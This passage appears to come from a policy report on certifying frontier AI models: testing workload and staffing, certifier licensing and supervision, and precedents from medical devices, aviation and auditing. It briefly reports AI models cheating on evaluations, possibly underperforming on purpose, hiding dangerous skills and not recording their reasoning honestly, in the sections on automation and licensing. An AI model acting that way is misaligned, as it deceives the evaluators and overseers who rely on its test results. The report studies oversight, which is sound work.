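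A minor update might be a week of extra training that makes the flagship's answers shorter, adds 0.1 percent to its training compute and gives it no new tools. The company reruns an agreed set of hazard and safeguard tests, finds every result within the certificate's margins, notifies the certifier and releases the update the same day. The certifier later repeats the tests on a random sample of such updates. Even a small change needs the safeguard tests, because a developer that checked only for new abilities could miss a weakening of the model's safeguards. OpenAI had to adjust how its GPT-6.2 models handle high-risk requests after noticing that they resisted attacks on their safeguards less well.

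A major update might add long-term memory and let the flagship work on a customer's computers for days without supervision, after further training that uses 15 percent more compute. Because this goes well beyond what the certifier tested, the company has to apply for recertification and keep the old version in service until the new one is certified. The certifier would repeat the cyberattack and loss-of-control tests in full, because the new features directly affect both risks. For biology, it could keep its earlier findings if a short set of tests showed no improvement in the model's skills. With luck, the whole process would take a few weeks, less than the original application.

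Removing a safeguard or publishing the model's parameters should also always count as major, as should a serious incident that contradicts the safety case. A company should make emergency repairs, such as closing a hole in a filter, at once and tell the certifier afterwards.

Many small updates can add up to a large change. If ten updates each improve a dangerous skill by 2 percent over the previous version, the total improvement is about 22 percent, though no single update would have attracted attention. The company should therefore compare every update with the version the certifier tested.

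## How much testing would be needed and who could do it

The number of testers a certification rule needs depends on how many models it covers, how often developers change them and how long the tests take. The yearly workload in hours is

(new covered models × hours per full certification) + (major changes × hours per recertification).

Suppose, for illustration, that eight developers each release three covered models a year and make two major changes to each. Fully certifying a model takes 4,000 hours of work, and recertifying it after a major change takes 800. The total is (24 × 4,000) + (48 × 800), or 134,400 hours a year. A full-time tester has perhaps 1,600 hours a year for such work after holidays, training and administration, so certification would require 84 full-time testers.

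Each covered model takes 5,600 hours of work, or 3.5 people for a year. If a fixed threshold came to cover three times as many models, 252 staff would be needed. If the threshold rose as frontier models advanced, the number might stay close to 84.

### Where the hours go

Full certifications make up most of the total, so the 4,000-hour estimate needs checking against real work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months. That is about 3,200 hours if they work full time. They will examine only whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. A certifier would also have to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks and pathogens. But Apollo's team will look at training and internal use across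 several models, which is more than one certificate requires. The 4,000-hour estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but probably not by a factor of ten.

Here is one way the hours might divide, again with invented figures. The time for attacking the safeguards equals three weeks of work by a team of 12.

| Task | Hours | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat models, scope and review of the safety case | 400 | Senior evaluators |
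| Tests of dangerous capabilities | 1,200 | AI researchers, hackers, biologists |
| Attacks on the safeguards | 1,150 | AI security specialists |
| Company security and internal use | 500 | Security auditors |
| Decision, report and corrections | 750 | Senior evaluators, lawyers, editors |

Nearly 60 percent of this work needs people who can make a model do dangerous things. If recertification involves the same mix of work, about 50 of the 84 staff need these rare skills. A certifier could recruit most of the others from security consultancies and audit firms.

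The formula understates the work once the rule has been in force for a while, because developers keep changing older models and certificates expire. If each model stays in service for two years, with two major changes in each year and one renewal that takes 800 hours, the total rises to 192,000 hours a year, or 120 staff. Screening 100 models to see which need certification, at 100 hours each, would occupy about six more people.

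Someone also has to build new tests as models become too capable for the old ones. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal of the evaluation company EquiStamp describes a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to exploit serious unpublished flaws in software. Canal's team would have to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. If certifiers spent a fifth of their time building tests, they would need 105 staff instead of the original 84.

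### How many models a threshold would cover

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts, year by year, how many models will exceed fixed thresholds of training compute, and it expects the number to keep rising. It assumes that the world's computing for AI grows about fourfold a year and that developers use 30 to 40 percent of it to train models for release. It then divides the training compute between large and small models in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 operations (90 percent range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148).

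Those are running totals, but certifiers need to know how many new models will arrive each year. In the table, the number of new models is the difference between successive median totals, and the number of staff is based on the example's 3.5 per model.

| Threshold | New models in 2026 | Staff | New models in 2028 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 operations | 32 | 112 | 48 | 168 |
| Above 10^26 operations | 17 | 60 | 34 | 119 |
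| At least a tenth of the largest training run | 15 | 53 | 15 | 53 |

A moving threshold therefore keeps the need for testing nearly flat, but only in the median case. The range for 2028 is 7 to 35 models, which would require about 25 to 123 staff. The example's figure of 24 models a year is close to the 23 that the same forecast implies for 2027 with a threshold of 10^26.

The number of actual models was roughly on course for the forecast of 45 by the end of 2025, which had a range of 32 to 64. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists 33 named models up to about the middle of 2025 that were trained with an estimated 10^25 operations or more, and it could not rule out another 22. Epoch labels ten of the 33 estimates speculative, because many developers no longer publish the details. Epoch also has a method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, but when it tested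 this on models whose compute it knew, the results were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. That is an average of nearly 60 new models a year, so keeping the threshold fixed could plausibly triple the example's workload by about 2030. Epoch's slow and fast scenarios for 2030 give 61 and 528 models. Its median for the start of 2027 is close to the 24 that *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts for the end of 2026, but both forecasts rely on the same Epoch database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

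Outsiders may also know less than they used to about the largest models. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of is for Grok 4, which came out in July 2025 and used about 5 × 10^26 operations. On that trend the largest run would now be nearly ten times bigger, so either growth has slowed sharply or developers have stopped disclosing their training compute. The second seems more likely. A regulator should plan its staffing from the notices that developers file, since public counts are out of date and partly guesswork.

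Neither forecast matches what one country's law would cover. Both include Chinese models that may never be sold there, and neither counts modified models separately. For example, Epoch counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A certifier would have to treat the two separately, since the extra training made R1 good at reasoning.

### What adds to the work

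In the example, a new developer with three covered models a year adds 10.5 to the number of staff needed, and the certifier also needs time to learn how an unfamiliar company works. Doubling the number of developers from eight to 16 doubles the staff needed to 168.

Frequent updates can increase staffing needs even more. If developers made a major change to each model every month instead of twice a year, testing for the eight developers alone would require 204 staff. How the law defines a major change may therefore affect staffing more than how many companies enter the industry. Developers can also respond to the definition by combining changes into one large release, which reduces the testing needed but delays improvements, including those to safety.

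Open-weight models could overwhelm any certifier if the law treated each modified copy as a new model. Suppose people make 1,000 fine-tuned versions of one certified open model. Recertifying them all, at 800 hours each, would take 500 staff for a year. If the original model's certificate covered ordinary copies, the certifier would need to screen only those that remove safeguards or add hazardous training. If there were 20 of these and the screen cleared half, recertifying the other ten would take 8,000 hours, or five staff for a year.

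A model with a billion users takes about as long to test as one with a million. More users will attract more attackers, which the certifier has to account for when it estimates the risk, but this only requires changing a number in a calculation and perhaps running some more test attacks. AI sales can therefore grow much faster than the need for certifiers.

### Why the average is not enough

Exactly 84 staff could complete a year's certification work in a year only if it arrived evenly. Suppose each full certification takes eight weeks and so needs a team of about 16. With 24 applications in a 50-week working year, an average of 3.84 teams would be in use (24 × 8 ÷ 50), so four teams look sufficient if applications arrive evenly.

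A standard result in queueing theory gives the average wait as s × P ÷ (c − a), where s is the length of a certification, c is the number of teams, a is the average number in use, and P is the probability that every team is busy when an application arrives. The formula assumes that applications arrive at random and that some certifications take much longer than others. With four teams, P is about 0.91 and the long-run average wait is about 46 weeks. A fifth team cuts the wait to between three and four weeks, and a sixth cuts it to less than one week.

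Six teams and the 24 people who handle recertifications make about 118 staff, compared with 84 on the simple calculation. The extra staff would often have no application to work on, but they could build tests in that time. A legislature that funds only enough staff for the average workload will get a long queue, even if it forecasts the number of models correctly.

Applications would probably arrive less evenly than this, because developers try to release models soon after their rivals do. If all eight developers finished a flagship in the same two months, certifiers would need about 125 people for those models alone. Early notice would let the regulator see a cluster coming and start some of the work during training.

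### Who could do the work today

Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* puts METR's staff at around 35. It had 30 earlier in 2026, according to The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?*. METR's November staff page lists 25 technical staff, not counting its leadership and policy teams. Even if all 25 gave up research and only certified models, they could cover seven a year at 3.5 staff-years each.

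Apollo's six people at OpenAI could handle fewer than two models a year at the same rate, and they are committed until the project ends. OpenAI's other three assessors are METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and METR also has six people inside Anthropic. The six companies that signed the White House accord have to find auditors by 31 December, so they are already competing for a handful of small groups.

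Governments have more people. Britain's AI Security Institute said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff. In theory that is enough to do all the work in the example, but only if the institute gave up the research that produces better tests. The American body, CAISI, started much smaller. Congress gave its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million for 2024, which would pay about 20 people at the top of METR's current salary scale and leave nothing for computing. The $100 million a year in the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have paid for about 200 on the same terms.

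METR advertises salaries of up to $503,000, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, says it has struggled to hire because it lacks qualified candidates, not money. Developers can offer the same people a share in a fast-growing company and access to the newest models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem is money, because evaluators need a viable business model (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Both may be right. A well-funded nonprofit can still fail to find experienced people if few other organizations have been able to train them, and students are unlikely to prepare for a career that depends on donations being renewed each year. Mandatory certification with a predictable start date would give students more reason to enter the field.

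The headcounts overstate the supply of available testers. METR uses large amounts of free model access from AI companies but has not accepted funding from them, so it might refuse to act as a certifier if developers paid it directly. Many people with the right experience used to work for developers. Koivula and Tlaie point out that such people often still hold shares in their old employer that they cannot yet sell. A strict conflict-of-interest rule would exclude some of the best-qualified testers, at least for a few years.

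New staff also take up the time of experienced ones. Suppose that in the first year a newcomer does 30 percent of a full workload and takes up 30 percent of an experienced tester's time. A group that doubled in size would then get no more done that year, but could do twice as much the next. A group that started with 25 experienced testers and doubled every year would have 100 after two years and 200 after three. So 84 staff seems achievable within a couple of years of a serious effort, and 252 would take longer, probably with some loss of quality.

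No existing group covers every hazard. METR, for example, has mostly studied what AI agents can do on computers, so it has little experience with pathogens. Brundage and colleagues suggest filling such gaps through subcontracting or consortia. The FRONTIER Act, the US House of Representatives bill, would let an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists while remaining responsible for all of it. A biodefence laboratory could then contribute its biologists without becoming a full certifier, though it could not serve every IVO at once.

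### What automation and reuse can save

AI models already do some of the checking. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), METR assessed GPT-5 partly by having an AI system review the model's written reasoning, which was too long for people to read in the time available. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR thought the approach would need considerable work as models became more capable.

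If automation halved the 2,350 hours of tests and attacks in each full certification but added 300 hours for checking the automated results, a full certification would take 3,125 hours instead of 4,000, and the number of staff needed would fall from 84 to 71. Even if the tests and attacks took no human time, 49 people would still be needed in this example for threat models, interviews, reports, decisions and recertifications. Automation helps most with recertification after small changes, because a certifier can rerun the same tests and look for differences.

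An automated check is also limited by the model that runs it. If that model comes from the same developer as the model under test, the two may share blind spots. If it comes from a rival, the developer will worry about leaking secrets. Certifiers could run an open-weight model on their own computers, but it would be weaker than the model it was checking. Automated review also depends heavily on models writing down their reasoning honestly, which they may not always do. Automation will probably improve the tests certifiers can run before it reduces the number of staff they need.

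Certifiers can save more time by reusing results. Many developers release a flagship together with smaller models based on it. If the second and third models from each developer in the example need only 2,000 hours, because the certifier already understands the company and its filters, the total falls to 102,400 hours, or 64 staff. After a few tests to confirm it, a certifier can reasonably assume that a smaller model has no more knowledge of pathogens than the flagship it came from. It should not assume that the smaller model's safeguards work equally well, because distillation can copy the flagship's skills without its refusals.

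Sharing results between countries could save even more. If five governments each required their own full certification, the work would need 420 staff instead of the example's 84, and developers would have to give five outside organisations access to their models. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute authorised its first outside evaluator, Scale AI, under an arrangement meant to avoid such duplication. Companies could take Scale AI's tests once and choose to share the results with safety institutes around the world, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale AI listed mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible subjects. Governments could easily share results on those, but they will be less willing to rely on a foreign certifier's judgement about biological weapons, or to share the classified information behind their own.

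### Three precedents

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 shows what can happen when a law takes effect before enough certifiers are approved. Makers of most medical devices above the lowest risk class need a certificate from a notified body, a private certifier that a national government has approved. The regulation set stricter standards for devices and made every notified body apply for approval again. More than 50 had been working under the old rules, but only about 20 had approval when the new rules took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. By October 2022, according to the European Commission, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. About 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024.

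Hospitals faced losing devices they had used for years. In March 2023 the EU moved the deadline from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the others. To qualify, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign an agreement with it by September of that year. The supply of notified bodies recovered to about 50 by 2025, several years later than the law had assumed.

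Much of the trouble came from products already on the market, and an AI rule would have the same problem on a smaller scale. If 24 models were already in use when the rule in the example began, certifying them in the first year would take another 96,000 hours, or 60 more staff for that year only. A legislature could let these models stay in service until their next major change or for a year, whichever came first, and many would be obsolete by then.

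The US Defense Department reduced the number of companies needing outside certification under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors protect sensitive information. The first version, in 2020, would have required outside certification of some 300,000 companies. In 2021 the department cut this to about 80,000 and let most of the others assess themselves. Its final programme rule of October 2024 estimated that 76,598 companies would need an outside assessor's certificate for the middle of three security levels.

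There were roughly 80 authorised assessment companies in autumn 2025, or about one for every 950 contractors. Since certificates last three years, each company would have to complete about six assessments a week. The department planned to begin with self-assessments in November 2025, add outside certification to contracts from November 2026 and reach full coverage in November 2028. These assessments are much simpler than testing a frontier model, because the assessor works through a list of 110 known security requirements. Even so, the department needed a three-year phase-in and a much smaller scope.

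Product testing in the United States grew without a general legal deadline. William Merrill founded what became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894, with two helpers and $350 worth of equipment, to test electrical products for insurers worried about fires. Its commercial successor, UL Solutions, had about 15,000 employees in 2024, which means staff grew by an average of about 7 percent a year. At that rate, METR would take more than 13 years to grow from 35 people to 84.

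UL could have grown faster in some periods if it had needed to, but the way it made testing routine seems more useful for AI. Once engineers had written a standard for fire doors or lamp cords, less specialised staff could apply it thousands of times. UL is also no longer the only choice for many products. Since 1988 the US workplace safety agency has recognised other laboratories to do similar tests, and there are now about 20. Tests for AI models become outdated too quickly for most certifiers to copy UL's approach fully, but they could still standardise the parts that change slowly, such as how to protect a model during testing, check that a safeguard is running and record what the testers were refused.

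### When a shortage becomes a ban or a rubber stamp

Suppose the certifiers in the example have 42 staff instead of 84. They can then properly test only 12 of the 24 models a year. If they keep their standards, 12 models will be waiting after one year and 24 after two. Since a model may be obsolete within a year or so, a wait that long amounts to a ban. If they instead certify all 24 each year, they can spend only half as many hours on each model, and will issue certificates that the tests don't fully support.

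Under a ban of this kind, newcomers would be the first developers unable to find a certifier, because certifiers with too much work will prefer large, familiar clients. The regulator should publish how long developers wait, separately for those with and without a previous certificate. It should also watch for developers that withdraw applications, release models only abroad, or keep their strongest models for internal use. When developers wait longer for testing to start than the tests take, most of the delay comes from the shortage of certifiers.

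Certification without thorough testing is hard to notice, because everyone involved seems satisfied. Some of the signs have already appeared in voluntary testing. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days with a model instead of weeks, and that they often share a single access point, which has a usage limit, with other testing groups. A law could give certifiers a right to access and time, but it could not give them staff, and an understaffed certifier may shorten its own tests.

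The simplest measure of testing is the number of hours spent on each certificate. If it falls from 4,000 to 1,000 while models become more capable, certifiers should have to show which automated tests have replaced the lost hours. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, suggests that if every model scores 95 percent on a test, companies may be training on it. If certifiers refuse very few models, they could be lax, or developers could be fixing their models before applying. To tell which, the regulator would need to look at how often certifiers demand changes during certification.

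### Phasing in

A legislature can avoid much of this by starting small. In the first year of the example, it could require certification only of each developer's most capable model, which would mean eight models and 28 staff, plus some spare capacity. Adding a second model from each developer would raise the number of staff to 56, and adding the third would raise it to 84. The certifiers would gain experience with the most important models first, and the legislature would find out whether 4,000 hours was a sensible estimate before much depended on it.

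The objection to a phase-in is that dangerous models will go uncertified in the meantime, and AI changes so fast that three years could cover several generations of models. The duty to give notice and the short screen should therefore apply to everyone from the start. Both are cheap, and a model that did badly on the hazard tests could then move to the front of the queue for certification even if it was not its developer's flagship. The phases would mainly delay certification of models that look less dangerous. A legislature could also begin with less thorough audits and require more as certifiers gained experience, though it should be careful about doing this for flagships.

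Each phase could begin on a fixed date or when there are enough certifiers. A fixed date encourages investors and students to prepare, but the medical device law shows the risk of setting one without checking the supply of certifiers. The FRONTIER Act makes the start depend on capacity, but its test is rather crude. Once the first licensed IVO had room for even one client, a one-year deadline would start for every very large developer. A year later there might still be too few IVOs for all of them, and developers would face penalties for failing to hire one.

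A better trigger would compare total capacity with expected demand. The Government Accountability Office's proposed yearly report on the IVO market could provide the capacity figure, and developers' notices could provide the demand figure. Each phase might begin when licensed certifiers could handle 125 percent of the expected hours, which leaves some room for several models arriving at once. But capacity may never reach that level, because investors have little reason to fund certifiers before anyone must use them, and developers that dislike the rule have no reason to help. The rule should therefore also set a final date, after which a government agency tests whatever the private certifiers cannot. If the legislature extends that date, it should copy the EU's condition and give more time only to developers that have already applied.

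## Licensing and supervising the certifiers

A bad certifier can do more harm than no certifier, because people will rely on its certificates. The law therefore has to settle who may certify and who checks their work. A public agency could test the models and issue the certificates itself. Private bodies with a government licence could do both jobs and compete for clients. Or private bodies could run the tests and an agency could decide whether the model passes.

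| | Agency tests and decides | Licensed private certifiers compete | Private bodies test, agency decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Must hire its own hackers and biologists | Several firms develop different methods | Needs only enough experts to challenge the testers |
| Pay | Usually tied to public salary scales | Whatever the fees will support | Market pay for testers, public pay for the deciders |
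| Secrecy | Can use classified intelligence; one organisation to protect | Few staff with clearances; each certifier is another target for thieves | Can add classified evidence at the decision; two organisations to protect |
| Speed | One queue, which depends on the budget | Can grow with demand, but may hurry to please a client | Adds a second step of perhaps two weeks |
| Accountability | Answers to legislators and courts | Answers to the licensing authority, and in practice to clients too | Agency answers for the decision, though each side can blame the other |

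The size of Britain's AI Security Institute suggests that hiring enough specialists is less of a problem for a public agency than it sounds. A public body can also be exempt from civil service pay scales. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created to supervise American auditors, will spend $272.9 million on personnel in 2026, according to Thomson Reuters. It has between 817 and 864 employees, so this comes to about $325,000 each, including benefits.

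### The argument for competing regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, has made the best-known case for private competition. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that governments know too little about AI to write detailed technical rules. Industry bodies know enough, but nobody elected them to decide how much risk the public should bear. (Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.)

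Hadfield and Clark propose that the government set the outcomes it wants, license several private regulators that can achieve them, and make every AI company buy the services of one. The regulators are meant to compete on cost and efficiency, not on how well they protect the public, because any that falls below the required outcome loses its licence. The prospect of profit would attract investors and engineers to building better tests, which Hadfield and Clark think governments are bad at. A regulator could also hold licences in several countries, sparing developers some duplicate testing.

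In one hypothetical scheme close to certification, a government that wanted to stop models from helping terrorists make biological toxins would license companies to attack the models. An expert group would judge whether each company's methods justified high confidence that a model could resist the strongest known attacks. The standard would start out general and become more specific as the group gained experience.

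The argument for licensing certifiers is strongest in industries with many companies and frequent, visible harm. Hadfield and Clark point out that a government might supervise five or ten regulators more easily than 1,000 companies. But if only about eight developers need certificates, there may be almost as many certifiers as developers. Hadfield and Clark accept that an industry of two or three companies could hardly support a competitive market.

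Measuring outcomes is a bigger difficulty. A government can count accidents involving self-driving cars and take away the licence of a private regulator whose clients' cars crash too often. This does not work for disasters that are meant never to happen, because even bad certifiers could have a clean record. Suppose certifiers pass 24 models a year, each in service for a year, and the legal limit is a one in 10,000 chance of disaster per model. If every certificate were wrong and the true risk were one in 1,000 per model, there would still be a 79 percent chance of no disaster in ten years (0.999^240). The supervisor would therefore have to judge the certifiers' methods, which requires much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

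### Competing on leniency

Developers have a reason to choose a lenient certifier if they can tell it from a strict one and the supervisor can't. The best evidence that certifiers respond to such demand comes from car emissions inspections, where drivers mostly want to pass and other people breathe the exhaust.

In Chile, the government decides how many private firms may inspect cars in each local market and sometimes adds one. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, used more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles to compare the same vehicles and firms before and after a competitor arrived. A car's chance of passing at an existing firm rose by nearly 10 percentage points. On the emissions test alone, the pass rate rose from 90 to about 95 percent, so firms failed about half as many cars. Pass rates began to rise at least six months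 before the new competitor opened, perhaps because firms wanted a reputation for easy passes. Nearby air pollution increased by about 20 percent.

Most of the effect came from the first competitor. This may explain why American studies found such small effects, since the markets they studied already had many inspection stations. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* used 28 million emissions tests and found that stations with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. But according to Barahona and colleagues, the difference was less than 0.1 percentage points for each extra competitor within 0.2 miles.

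A developer has more reason to want a strict certifier than a driver with a polluting car has to want a strict emissions test, because a disaster would hurt the developer too and some of its customers will care who certified its model. But a certifier would depend more on each client than an inspection station does. A station that fails one driver loses one customer among thousands. If eight developers share four certifiers, each certifier has two clients on average, and losing one could cost it half its income.

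Barahona and colleagues conclude that firms should compete for the right to be a market's only provider, as already happens in Spain, Portugal and Ireland. An AI regulator could similarly invite bids to certify all covered models for five years. But the regulator would then have no other certifier to compare the winner with, and could not dismiss the winner without stopping releases. Separate contracts for biology, cyberattacks and loss of control would reduce the damage from one bad choice. The regulator could instead keep several firms but restrict customers' freedom to choose between them, an option the Chilean study also considers.

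### When the public side is weak

An agency that makes the final decision can still fail if it depends on others for the facts. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected employees of aircraft manufacturers check designs on its behalf. Boeing pays its own "authorized representatives", but they are supposed to act for the FAA. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down.

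Congressional investigators found that the arrangement created inherent conflicts of interest. AirInsight reports that in several cases authorized representatives failed to give the FAA important information that could have made the aircraft safer. But FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts, who had no such conflict, "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). Moving the decision to a public agency would not have stopped managers from overruling those experts.

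The FAA could hardly have done all the work itself. The aviation blog View from the Wing, in *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, counts roughly 400 FAA certification engineers and at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. But the FAA could take back particular tasks. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final certificate for each finished 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787.

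From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months their findings were comparable, and the FAA (2026) gave Boeing full responsibility for the certificates again from 20 July. This is better evidence than the FAA had in 2023, when, according to View from the Wing, officials tried to restore Boeing's authority over the 787 on the basis of three inspections. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the weeks. The comparison also tested only whether finished aircraft matched an approved design, whereas the fatal fault in the 737 MAX was in the design.

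An agency should probably decide whether flagship AI models pass, and licensed certifiers should decide on the rest. If eight flagships a year each took 750 hours to decide and write up, the agency would need about four people for the decisions, plus enough experienced testers to challenge what the private bodies tell it. The testers should sign the findings of fact and the agency should sign the judgment, so that neither can blame the other. If the agency passes a model against the testers' advice, it should have to publish its reasons.

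### What a licence should require

Under the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the US House of Representatives, the Under Secretary could license an IVO only after finding that it had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. Every element of the IVO's plan would also have to be adequate, in the Under Secretary's judgment, "to ensure" that the models it assesses achieve acceptable risk mitigation. Read literally, this second condition is impossible to meet, because an assessor can find a fault but can't make the developer repair it. It would be better to require that the plan be likely to detect serious faults.

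*Competence and method.* An applicant's plan must give its staff's qualifications, the tests it proposes and how it will keep them up to date. It must also explain how the applicant would prescribe corrections and check them. Expert panels on particular risks could advise on who gets a licence. An excellent plan doesn't prove competence, so the licensing agency could also train a model to hide a dangerous skill, give it to each applicant, and see who finds the skill. The approved method and the test questions should both stay partly secret.

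*Security.* A certifier that holds a copy of a model's weights (its parameters) is a target for thieves. The Act lets developers impose reasonable security rules on an IVO if the rules are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential information. The IVO must report any material limits on its access. But the Act does not require an applicant's plan to cover security for model weights, and it should. Certifiers should normally test on the developer's own computers and take nothing away. A certifier that has to hold the weights should protect them at least as well as the developer does.

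The Act is stricter about the auditors who check whether developers follow their own frameworks than about IVOs. It bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. For IVOs, it leaves the details to regulations, which must require them to report their funding and audit their own staff for conflicts of interest. Putting the same bans in the statute for both would be simpler. The licence should also require approval before anyone buys a certifier. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study of regulatory markets, raises the possibility that AI companies would buy up start-ups in this business.

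*Consulting.* In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal, and Congress then barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A certifier should not sell a developer advice on how to pass. The FRONTIER Act makes it hard to separate certifying from advising, because it requires an IVO to recommend corrections and then judge whether the developer's response is adequate. An IVO that designs the fix will be judging its own work, so it should explain what is wrong and what evidence would show that the problem is fixed, and leave the design of the fix to the developer.

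Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between developers and auditors. An auditor who hopes to join a developer may go easy on its model. American law bars an audit firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit within the past year. An AI rule should also cover technical staff, whom developers most want to hire. Long waits would worsen the shortage of testers, so people who leave a developer could be allowed to test other companies' models immediately.

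*Subcontracting.* Under the Act, a subcontractor has the same duties as the IVO for the work it does, including those on conflicts of interest and confidentiality. This stops an IVO from avoiding those duties by passing work to a body with weaker rules. It may also deter a university laboratory from lending two biologists for a month, so the regulator should offer a short standard form for small contracts.

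### Losing the licence

The Act lists six findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence. The right-hand column lists the evidence each finding would probably need.

| Ground for revocation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The plan is materially misleading or inaccurate | Comparison of the plan with the IVO's working papers |
| The IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work | Test logs and hours spent |
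| A material change compromises its independence | Records of owners, funding and staff |
| Models it verified fail to achieve acceptable risk mitigation | A repeat assessment or a serious incident |
| New technology has made its methods obsolete | Newer tests that find faults its own tests miss |
| It has failed to meet its other duties under the Act | Late, missing or false reports |

As an exception to the fourth ground, an IVO keeps its licence if it reported the weakness and recommended adequate corrections, and the failure happened only because the developer did not make them. That is fair, but it gives IVOs a reason to report every conceivable weakness and recommend a correction for each. A developer that receives 200 recommendations may overlook the three that matter. The regulator should make IVOs rank their findings and should refuse the exception when an IVO buried the relevant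 warning among minor ones.

Revocation is also so severe that a supervisor may avoid it. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left only four large audit firms, and regulators have had good reason to fear losing another since. If there were four AI certifiers, closing one would leave about a quarter of the clients without a certifier. The Under Secretary's rules on corrective action could include milder penalties, but the statute should name some. For example, the supervisor could fine a certifier, stop it from taking new clients, or require a second body to countersign its certificates for a year.

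### How to detect weak work

The simplest check is to repeat some of the certifier's tests. Suppose a certifier misses a serious fault in one in five of the models it passes, and the supervisor's own tests find such a fault 70 percent of the time. If the supervisor retests six of these models, it has a 60 percent chance of finding at least one missed fault (1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.7)^6). At 1,000 hours each, the six retests would occupy fewer than four people for a year. Reading the certifier's working papers takes less time and shows whether it had evidence for its conclusions, but not whether its tests were good.

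Part of the sample should be random. Choosing only the models most likely to be dangerous finds more faults, but the results are then a poor measure of the certifier's average work. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order extra assessments to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings.

The supervisor can also have two certifiers examine the same model without seeing each other's results. Suppose one finds 12 serious faults, the other finds ten, and six are on both lists. The second certifier found half of the first one's faults. If it found about half of all the faults, there are about 20 in total (12 × 10 ÷ 6). Together they found 16, so about four remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. The estimate will be too low if both certifiers use similar tests, because they will tend to miss the same faults. This check doubles the cost of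 testing, so a supervisor might use it on only one or two flagship models a year.

Comparing pass rates costs almost nothing but shows much less. If one certifier passes nine of ten models and another passes six, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30 percent of the time. The stricter certifier may also have had worse models to test. Supervisors can learn more by checking whether developers that switch certifiers start getting similar models passed.

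Pass rates don't help an agency detect lenient certifiers if all of them are equally lenient. Barahona and colleagues note that enforcement in Chile is much less effective when firms all misreport in similar ways. An agency can avoid this problem by certifying a few models itself as a benchmark. An older study that Barahona and colleagues cite found that state inspectors in California rejected cars more than twice as often as private firms did.

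Serious incidents also provide evidence about a certifier's quality. Suppose half of all certifiers are careful and pass models with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, while the other half are careless and pass models with a one in 1,000 chance. After a disaster, the probability that the model's certifier was careless rises from 50 to 91 percent. That is a good reason to investigate the certifier, but not to punish it without an investigation, because even careful certifiers will sometimes be unlucky. Reviewers should examine what the certifier knew at the time, since warnings look much clearer afterwards. They should also study near misses, because relying on disasters for data would be unacceptable.

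### What the audit regulator's record shows

The PCAOB has supervised auditors this way for two decades. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose most audits by risk and some at random, and they publish the share in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The table gives these deficiency rates from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

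| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The PCAOB (2026) points out that a deficient audit does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. Even so, these figures are sobering for a mature profession with written standards and annual inspections, neither of which AI certifiers will have at first.

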